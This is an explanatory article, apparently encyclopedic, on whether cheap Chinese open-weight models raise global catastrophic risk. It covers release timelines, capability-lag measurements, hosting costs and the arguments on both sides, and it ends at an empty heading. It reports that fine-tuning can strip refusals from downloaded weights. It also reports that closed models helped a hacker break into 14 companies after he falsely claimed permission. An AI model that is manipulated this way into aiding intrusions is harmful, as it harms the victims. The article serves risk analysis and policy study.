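# Global catastrophic risk from cheap, capable Chinese open-weight models

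## What open-weight models are and what the dispute is about

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Their models are less capable but far cheaper to use than the best closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's website or programming interface (API). Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether releasing such open-weight models makes a global catastrophe more likely.

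### Weights, and what a download permits

A large language model is a long series of calculations. Software splits a text into short pieces called tokens, turns each piece into a list of numbers, multiplies those numbers by large tables of other numbers, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The numbers in the tables, called weights or parameters, determine what the model produces in response to an input, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues explain in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a Stanford policy brief. Training adjusts the weights over trillions of tokens to improve the predictions, and the resulting values store what the model has learned about subjects such as grammar, programming or chemistry.

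The weights are the expensive part of a model. The program that runs them is short, and free versions exist. Moonshot AI's download page for its largest model, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, but running the model at a useful speed takes a server full of specialised chips.

Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can run it without an account or an internet connection, and the developer doesn't see their requests. Hospitals and banks value this because their data never leaves the building. Users can also change the model's behaviour through fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) gives the example of Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, which a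 Singaporean programme built on Alibaba's Qwen to handle Southeast Asian languages. Because the user picks the training data, the same technique can make a model better at Malay or less likely to refuse a dangerous request.

In a related technique called distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of another, which passes on ability at a fraction of the original cost. Meinhardt and colleagues describe how DeepSeek did this in January 2025, using the step-by-step reasoning of its own R1 model to train smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. These models have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, imitate R1's reasoning and cost much less to run. Distillation needs only outputs, so it also works on closed models if someone can collect enough of their answers.

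Publication is also irreversible in practice. A developer can delete the download page, but copies on other people's machines keep working.

### How open weights differ from API access and from full open source

With API access, every request goes to the developer's servers. The developer can log requests, block some of them, close an account or withdraw the model altogether. A filter or monitor that runs on those servers is a service-level safeguard. DeepSeek offers its models both as a hosted service and as a download, and ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) points out that the hosted version's filters are not included with the weights. If the developer trained the model itself to refuse some requests, the downloaded copy will tend to refuse them too, at least until somebody retrains it.

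Full open source usually includes the training data, the complete source code and an account of the training process as well as the weights, as Lv notes in *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* (2026). An outsider with all of this and enough computing power could rebuild the model and check what went into it, while one with only the weights can use and alter the model but has to infer its origins from its behaviour. Few developers publish everything, so Meinhardt and colleagues treat openness as a gradient. Companies and newspapers often write "open source" when they mean open weights, and most of the Chinese models in this dispute are only open-weight.

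A licence sets out what a downloader may lawfully do. DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence, a short text that universities and software firms have used for decades. It lets anyone use, copy, modify, redistribute and sell the work. The only condition is that the copyright notice and licence text stay attached. It disclaims all liability and has no clause about harmful uses. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, which is similarly permissive and adds a grant of patent rights. Moonshot released Kimi K2 under a modified MIT licence that requires attribution in products that have more than 100 million monthly users or earn more than $20 million a month. It wrote its own licence for the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro. These differences matter a good deal to businesses but much less to the risk of catastrophe, because licence terms are unlikely to deter someone planning mass murder.

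### The developers and their releases

DeepSeek is a startup that grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. It released its R1 model on 20 January 2025 (DeepSeek, 2025). R1 brought Chinese open-weight models to worldwide attention and set off the largest one-day loss of market value in US stock market history, at the chipmaker Nvidia. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, develops the Qwen family. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup backed by Alibaba and Tencent, makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM series. Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly. One is the search company Baidu, whose chief executive was a leading Chinese advocate of closed models until the company switched to open releases in June 2025.

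American and European companies publish weights too. Meta released its open-weight Muse Glimmer model in August 2026, and France's Mistral has published weights for years. But the Chinese releases have been more frequent and mostly stronger.

The models have also grown. Eighteen months after R1, which has 671 billion parameters, Moonshot published Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) called it the largest open-weight model to date. Parameter counts are a poor guide to ability, partly because most of these models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small share of the weights is used to produce each token (37 billion of 671 billion in R1's case).

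Developers sometimes show a model before they publish its weights. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 in July 2026 and published the weights on 13 August. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026), and the weights were on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by 5 November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

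| Date | Model | Details | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion parameters, MIT licence | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| 29 April 2025 | Alibaba Qwen3 | Up to 235 billion parameters, Apache 2.0 | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| 11 July 2025 | Moonshot Kimi K2 | 1 trillion parameters, modified MIT licence | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| 28 July 2025 | Z.ai GLM-4.5 | Up to 355 billion parameters, MIT licence | Meinhardt and colleagues |
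| 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | Preview version | DeepSeek |
| 27 July 2026 | Moonshot Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion parameters | Xinhua |
| By mid-August 2026 | Z.ai GLM-5.2 | Part of a summer wave of updates | Lv |
| 13 August 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Official version | Lv |
| 13 August 2026 | Alibaba Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion parameters; Alibaba's first open weights for a top-tier "Max" model | Lv |
| 10 September 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Updated on 17 October | DeepSeek |
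| By 5 November 2026 | Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion parameters, Moonshot's own licence | TechNode |

Two more large models, Tencent's Hy4 and Meituan's LongCat-2.5, appeared in November 2026. People's Daily (人民日报) covered both in a survey of China's open-source models, *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), but did not specify whether their weights were available for download.

### Three meanings of "catastrophic"

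People on both sides of the dispute speak of catastrophic risk, and they often mean events of very different size.

The largest scale comes from the academic literature on global catastrophic risk. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* draws the boundary loosely. It includes an event that causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, but not one that causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in losses, such as a major earthquake. A global catastrophe in this sense means roughly millions of deaths, or comparable damage worldwide.

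Legal definitions set much lower thresholds. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most advanced models, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of a few ways, such as through expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The death threshold is 200,000 times lower than Bostrom and Ćirković's upper mark. For comparison in money, the White House put the cost of the 2017 NotPetya malware at about $10 billion, which is ten times the Californian figure (if all of it counted as property damage) and a thousandth of the $10 trillion mark.

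Developers categorize risk differently. DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. The policy defines these categories by kind of harm, not by number of deaths. Within each category, it grades each new model mainly by comparing it with existing models.

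A finding on one of these scales is weak evidence about the others. Suppose a test shows that a model can help a criminal group cause a billion dollars of damage to company networks. Killing millions of people would take further steps, perhaps a pathogen that spreads or an attack that keeps power grids down for months, and the model may not help with the hardest one. Likewise, good evidence that a model cannot bring about a global catastrophe does not show that it couldn't help kill a few hundred people. A developer's grade is even harder to translate, because a rating such as "weaker than the best existing open model" is reassuring only if the existing model is safe.

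Global catastrophes are also too rare for anyone to estimate their rate from past cases. Small harms are common enough to count, but using them to estimate the rate of catastrophes requires an assumption about how damage is distributed, which varies by domain. A single release of a pathogen can start a pandemic that kills millions, whereas a chemical attack mostly harms people nearby.

### The case for alarm

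One statement of the worry is *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems and sees a serious and growing threat to US national security. A threat to one country's security can fall well short of a global catastrophe, so the argument needs more premises to reach that far:

1. The strongest Chinese open-weight models have, or will soon have, abilities that matter for causing mass harm.
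2. Because the models are cheap and free to copy, these abilities reach a great many actors, including people whom a closed developer would refuse or ban.
3. Safeguards do not hold once an actor has the weights.
4. Some of those actors want to cause harm on a global scale, and the model would give them enough uplift (a higher chance of completing the task) to make success a realistic possibility.
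5. Compute governance, which steers AI development through control over chips, data centres and training compute, cannot stop this, because using or altering a finished model takes far less computing power than training one.

The conclusion is that these releases raise the probability of a global catastrophe enough to justify action, and that one of the main tools for controlling AI does not offset the increase.

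The first four premises form a chain, and the argument about deliberate misuse is only as strong as the weakest of them. Their combined effect has a simple form. Let *N* be the number of people who gain access, *q* the share of them who would attempt mass harm, *s*₀ their chance of success with everything already available, and *s*₁ their chance with the new model. The expected number of additional catastrophes is then

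*N* × *q* × (*s*₁ − *s*₀).

In an invented example, if a model had a million users and one in 100,000 tried to cause a catastrophe, there would be ten attempts. If the model raised each attempt's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.1%, its release would add 0.009 expected catastrophes. At ten million deaths per catastrophe, that is about 90,000 expected deaths. This is why people who think catastrophe very unlikely can still find the releases alarming. This calculation leaves out loss of control, which could begin with a user who meant no harm.

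The fifth premise is about the remedy. If it is false, the danger may be just as large, but governments can reduce it.

### The case for openness

DeepSeek's policy defends open weights on several grounds. According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, they include faster research, outside scrutiny of how models behave, and less dependence on any single point of failure. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, adds a political argument: closed development lets a few companies and nations monopolise both the benefits and the risks of AI. Put as premises, the case runs:

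1. The marginal risk of a release, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and tools already make possible, is small.
2. The models remain below the level of ability at which catastrophe becomes likely.
3. Safety research and defence gain from open weights, because researchers can examine and modify the models and defenders can run them on their own systems.
4. Open weights spread power over AI among more countries, companies and individuals, which is itself a protection against some of the worst outcomes.

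The conclusion is that the releases do more good than harm, and that restricting them would cost more safety than it bought.

The dispute does not divide neatly by country. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, in an open letter that Lv quotes, argued that simply banning foreign open models would not solve the underlying problems of American AI developers. China's first authoritative discussion of risks from open-weight models appeared in a 2025 governance framework, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). DeepSeek itself grants part of the alarmed side's third premise. It acknowledges in its AI risk management policy that a developer has less control over how people use a model once the weights are released, as 刘 reported in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026).

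The two sides disagree most directly about *s*₁ − *s*₀, the difference a release makes to a would-be attacker. That difference depends heavily on what *s*₀ includes. If it includes every earlier open release, each new model may add only a little, but many small additions could still help attackers a great deal. The claim that models remain below a danger threshold may be true of Kimi K3.1 Pro and false of a successor a year later, and nobody can recall the weights once they are released. The arguments from defence and from the spread of power do not depend on the danger being small, but the benefits would have to be very large to outweigh a real increase in the risk of millions of deaths.

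## How far Chinese open models trail the closed frontier

The best Chinese open-weight models reach a given level of ability two to eight months after the best publicly released closed models, depending on who measures and on which tasks. This capability lag matters to both sides of the dispute. The alarmed side's first premise is that open models have dangerous abilities or soon will, and the lag indicates roughly how soon. The lag also gives defenders time to prepare.

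### How CAISI turns test scores into months

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs American and Chinese models on the same tasks. It combines the results using item response theory, a method from psychological testing. From many students' answers to many exam questions, the method can estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

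Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

*p* = σ(θ − δ),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the task solves it half the time. When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out of the comparison, so the ratio of their odds of success depends only on the gap between their abilities. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds by ten.

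In its evaluation of the April 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) fitted this formula to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each give or take 28 points. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5 has odds of about 14 to 1 and solves it about 93% of the time. If V4 Pro solves a harder task one time in ten, GPT-5.5 solves it about 61% of the time.

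CAISI converts points into months by fitting one straight line through the scores of successive record-setting American models and another through those of the Chinese ones. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, which came to about eight months. A direct comparison gives the same result, since V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

The formula gives each model a single ability score, which assumes that a model better at one thing is better at everything. V4 Pro fits this assumption poorly. It scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience, a set of hard science problems (74% to 72%), but clearly lower on a set of hacking puzzles (32% to 46%). The eight-month gap is an average across domains, and the gap is much larger in some than in others.

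### Why DeepSeek's own figures suggested two months

By DeepSeek's own account, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI traced the disagreement to the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions that DeepSeek also reported, CAISI's own run put V4 Pro at 90% and Opus 4.6 at 91%. The gaps opened on tests missing from DeepSeek's report:

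| Test | What it involves | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench, private | Rewriting a program in another programming language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 285 difficult hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |

Developers can train on material that resembles a public test, deliberately or by accident, and they choose which results to publish. Tests are harder to game when the developer has never seen the tasks. But training on similar material can't explain everything, since the hacking challenges are public too. Some older tests have also become too easy to separate the models. V4 Pro, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 all scored at least 92% on CAISI's three mathematics contests. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not pick the ones that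 made a Chinese model look weak.

The pattern recurred in June with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8. Its overall ability was close to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

### The UK institute's hacking tests

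The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the lag only in hacking ability. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and uses two kinds of test.

The 70 narrow tasks each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. The easiest suit a technically minded beginner, while the eight hardest usually require a decade of experience. Each model got five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed like the best closed models from four months before it at every level of difficulty. V4 Pro performed like one from five months before it.

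The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps to take it over, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the hacking frontier even when it was new.

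UK AISI concluded that the leading open models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months. Its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and because a stalled run may reflect poor long-range planning rather than poor hacking. It also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimates their abilities slightly.

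The closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro matched were all from February 2026 or earlier. In April, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. UK AISI cautioned that its July result did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

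### Measurements from autumn 2026

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave it a score of 160 on Epoch AI's index, which combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks. That put it between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and below Mythos Preview (165). The newest closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

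*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI analyst Barry, puts the lag at six to seven months, counting back from October. When GLM-5.3 came out in August, closed models at its level were only four or five months old, which agrees well with UK AISI's range. The lag grows every day until the next open release, so a figure measured at release is always lower than one measured later in that period.

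*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the most recent measurement, counts the days between the public release of the first closed model to reach a given score on a general index of ability and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which had been released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release, so on this measure Chinese developers lead American ones in open weights by about three months.

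That lag could grow to as much as nine months because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation from American models, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*.

### Why the figures differ

There are at least four different estimates of how far GLM-5.2 trails closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found it level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on a widely used general index. CAISI's comparison implies an overall lag of about six months, and UK AISI found a lag of four months on narrow hacking tasks and almost seven on simulated networks.

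| Open model | Measured on | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Five domains, some tests held out | About 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow hacking tasks | 5 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General index | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| GLM-5.2 | Several domains, some tests held out | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 months | UK AISI |
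| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Almost 7 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Hacking index | 6–7 months by October | Mantell and Stewart |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | General index | 64 days at release, 93 by December | Raschka |

Estimates of the gap vary partly because it depends on the subject tested. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model beat GPT-5 on a mathematics contest (93% to 92%) but scored 51% against GPT-5's 66% on a hacking benchmark. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists studies with lags ranging from an average of three months for general ability in October 2025 to about seven months for working out furniture assembly from photographs in September 2026.

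Long tasks widen the gap because errors compound. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a single failure ends it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes the attack in 52% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it in 19%. Two models that score nearly the same on single questions can therefore differ widely in how often they complete a whole attack.

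The measured lag also depends on how many tokens testers allow. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could complete half of the hacking tasks that take a human expert about 3.1 hours. When testers reran its failures with a budget of 10 million tokens, that figure rose to 10.5 hours. Giving one model a bigger budget than another can therefore create a lag or hide one. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot ran all of Kimi K3's benchmarks at maximum effort, which typically uses many more tokens than similar tests of its closed rivals. His median guess for K3's lag was six months, about twice the 95 days that Raschka calculated. CAISI holds budgets constant across models. UK AISI checked its narrow-task result with a limit of 50 million tokens per task and found that each open model still matched the same closed models.

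The estimated lag also depends on the rule for matching open models to closed ones. Developers release models every few weeks or months, so a closed model rarely has exactly the same score as the open one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an analyst can match the open model to the next closed model above it or below it, or fit smooth lines through both groups. Raschka uses the model above, which tends to give short lags because that model is usually newer, while CAISI fits lines.

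The gap in ability can grow even while the lag in months stays the same, because the pace of progress changes. As thezvi puts it, "the months are denser now". Epoch AI found that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, with a gap in ability about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took about eight months to make that much progress.

Catastrophic misuse would be a long task whose solution isn't in any model's training data. The held-out tests and simulated networks resemble it more closely than science quizzes do, and on those tests and networks Chinese open models trail the closed frontier by roughly six to eight months. The component skills arrive sooner, with a lag of four to five months on the narrow hacking tasks.

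### Unreleased models

All these studies compare open models with closed ones that the public, or at least outside testers, can use. Companies finish models before they release them, and Raschka notes that they may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company releases a model three months after finishing it, an open model that matches it four months after release is seven months behind. The published figures therefore understate how far open developers trail the best existing models.

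The extra months from this hidden lead help defenders only if the company warns them or gives them early access, because they can't prepare for an ability they don't know about.

### The lag as time for defenders

The idea of using the lag this way predates the current models. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argued that controlling which systems exist and how they spread gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. The paper urged governments to also work on adaptation, which reduces the harm from an ability once it has spread. In the formula for expected catastrophes, controlling the spread keeps *N* small, and adaptation lowers *s*₁, an attacker's chance of success with the model.

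In 2025 Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, called this interval the "adaptation buffer". The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* defines it as the time between the first demonstration of an AI ability and its wide availability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner responds to the argument that there are enough malicious actors, and that future models could help them enough, to justify keeping such models out of general circulation. She considers it more realistic and less authoritarian to accept that abilities will spread and to use the buffer well.

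In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It expected another company to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). GPT-5.5 came close within weeks, completing The Last Ones in two of ten runs against three for Mythos Preview. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that the open model Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten runs (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). GLM-5.3, also open, came out in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that it could build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) without human help, as Mythos Preview can. They work for Anthropic, which sells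 closed models and has an interest in this conclusion, but Epoch AI's index also places the two models close together. Mythos Preview's lead over open models lasted about four months, less than the low end of Anthropic's estimate.

Defenders used the time to look for flaws, and Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But finding a flaw protects users only after the developer fixes it and they install the fix, and attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. For about $1,000 in computing, the model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built attacks that could steal a visitor's files and passwords as soon as a web page loaded. Finding thousands of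 flaws during a buffer therefore also creates thousands of short periods in which a fix is public but not yet installed, and attackers can use it to exploit the flaw.

Disclosures of critical vulnerabilities surged in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) treated that month as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, but took the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. Both readings fit, because either successful adaptation or a growing supply of attack tools would increase disclosures. The damage from attacks on those flaws would be better evidence than the number of flaws.

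The lag gives defenders enough time only if they can act before open models catch up. A cloud company can patch its own servers in days, well within the four-month lag. Hospitals and power stations may run the same equipment for decades, and new vaccines and protective equipment usually take years to reach everyone. For those defences, the lag shortens the period of exposure by only a few months.

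### Whether open models make restrictions on closed ones moot

Tom Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, went further than Toner. Writing in June in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, he argued that ordinary hacking no longer requires a frontier model and that the safeguards on open models are easy to remove. He concluded that strict guardrails and export bans on closed models would achieve little, and that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a Mythos-class model.

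Uren's main example is a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker had little skill and left his own CV on a server he used for the attacks. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security, and in more than 1,000 sessions they flagged only ten violations. Uren believes that Qwen 3.6, which runs on a local machine, would now work just as well. The case is good evidence that closed models fail to recognise a criminal with a plausible story, but it is weaker evidence about open models because the hacker didn't use one.

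Uren also concedes that open models could not yet run fully automated campaigns and mainly sped up the work of experts. The gap was still wide when he wrote. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% and Mythos Preview at 57%. Restricting Mythos Preview in June therefore kept attackers from a capability they could not get by downloading an open model. By October, GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. Uren's claim was then almost true of Mythos Preview, but not of the newer closed models, which scored 171. Restricting a closed model therefore does nothing about routine hacking, but it delays attackers' access to what only the newest models can do by several months.

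Restrictions might even lengthen the lag, because a developer cannot distil a model whose outputs it cannot collect. thezvi judges Kimi K3 to be "somewhat distilled" from other models. Nobody has measured how many months restrictions would add.

Uren's claim that a permanent barrier is unwinnable is better supported. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. States could enforce it at least partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, whereas copying model weights requires nothing as scarce.

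## How many actors a cheap release reaches

Copying a model's weights is easy, but running them takes computing power. An attacker can pay a hosting company per token, run the full model on chips they own or rent, or run a smaller model on an ordinary computer. These options differ in price, model quality and how many outsiders could notice what the attacker is doing.

### Paying by the token

Hosting companies charge separately for the tokens a model reads (input) and writes (output). Input that repeats an earlier request is much cheaper because the server has stored (cached) its earlier calculations. In April 2026, CAISI listed DeepSeek's prices for V4 Pro as $0.0145 per million tokens of cached input, $1.74 for new input and $3.48 for output. At those prices, a hundred million tokens, the most that UK AISI allowed for one attempt on its simulated company network, cost between $1.45 (all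 cached input) and $348 (all output).

The cost of real work falls in between. At every step of a long task, the model's input includes the earlier steps, so most of its tokens are cached input. If 90% are cached input, 8% new input and 2% output, 100 million tokens cost about $22.

DeepSeek later cut the output price to $0.87 per million tokens, then raised it in August to $3.96 at peak hours and half that off-peak, according to *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026). Output from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $50 per million tokens. After DeepSeek's increase, 100 million V4 Pro tokens cost from $2.20 to $396, according to its *Models & Pricing* page. The mixed task above still costs about $22 at peak hours because new input became cheaper.

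A developer's price rise also has limited effect on an open model, because other companies can host the same weights. On 4 December the April version of V4 Pro cost $1.51 per million output tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts V4 Flash input price by 65.4%* (2026). That is less than DeepSeek's off-peak price for the newer version. Customers whom DeepSeek bans can also switch to another host.

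A model with a low price per token can still be expensive per task if it needs more tokens to finish. CAISI therefore compared the full cost of tasks that both V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini solved. It chose GPT-5.4 mini because every other American model either performed significantly worse on public tests or cost significantly more per token. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

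This comparison weakens the claim that Chinese models make dangerous abilities accessible by being cheap, because a closed American model of similar ability already cost about the same. V4 Pro's release did add access that no single company can withdraw.

Any level of ability also gets cheaper quickly, whoever sells it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, a job that costs $348 today would cost $35 to $70 a year from now.

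### Hosting the full model

An attacker who doesn't want a hosting company to handle their requests needs chips they control, and the main obstacle is memory. At 4 bits (half a byte) each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes. The published files come to 1.56 terabytes, according to a user post on Hugging Face, because they store some of the parameters at higher precision. K3 uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, according to its Hugging Face download page, *Kimi K3*, but the chips have to hold all 2.8 trillion because different tokens use different parameters.

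No single chip has nearly enough memory to run Kimi K3. The setup guide for vLLM, a popular program for running language models, specifies at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips (vLLM's *Kimi K3*). These have 288 gigabytes each, or 2.3 terabytes in total, which leaves room for the text the model is processing. One team reported running K3 on 16 of the older H200 chips (Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*). Spheron, which sells computing power, puts the minimum at 32 chips for the still older H100.

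An H100 costs roughly $40,000, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026). Thirty-two would cost about $1.3 million, before networking, electricity and skilled staff. Renting is much cheaper for a short job. At an assumed $3 an hour each, 32 H100s would cost about $16,000 a week. Cloud companies usually know who is paying, though they may not inspect what their customers run.

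The top open models are not getting easier to host. MiniMax-M4, which the Chinese company MiniMax announced in December, has 2.74 trillion parameters, according to Local Model Watch (*MiniMax-M4*, 2026). Smaller versions of top models need far less memory. DeepSeek's V4 Flash has 304 billion parameters, which would take up about 152 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Four H100 GPUs, which cost around $160,000 in total, would hold them comfortably.

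### Shrinking and distilling

Users often shrink a model by quantisation, storing each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory needed by three quarters. Moonshot has already quantised K3, which it trained to work at 4 bits. Shrinking it further usually reduces quality noticeably, according to Yotta Labs (2026), another vendor of computing power.

Developers also publish versions for small machines. In November Tencent released quantised weights of its Hy4 flash model for desktop computers (TechNode, *Tencent brings Hy4 flash to desktop computers with quantized model release*, 2026). Distillation can produce much smaller models. In May 2025 DeepSeek distilled an updated R1 into a version of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, it would take up about 4 gigabytes and fit on many laptops. It scored 61% on the science test GPQA-Diamond, compared with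 60% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading closed model released seven months earlier.

Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming chip costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best in the world from six to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real delay may be longer because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. In its table, for example, Tencent's Hunyuan 7B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA-Diamond but scored 58% on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge, where Sonnet scored 77%. Most of the scores also come from question-and-answer tests and user ratings, which are a poor guide to performance on long tasks.

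If the estimate still holds, an attacker who can wait a year will need only a gaming computer to run a model that does as well on such tests as today's best models. There would then be no hosting company, cloud provider or payment record to expose them.

### The argument from many actors

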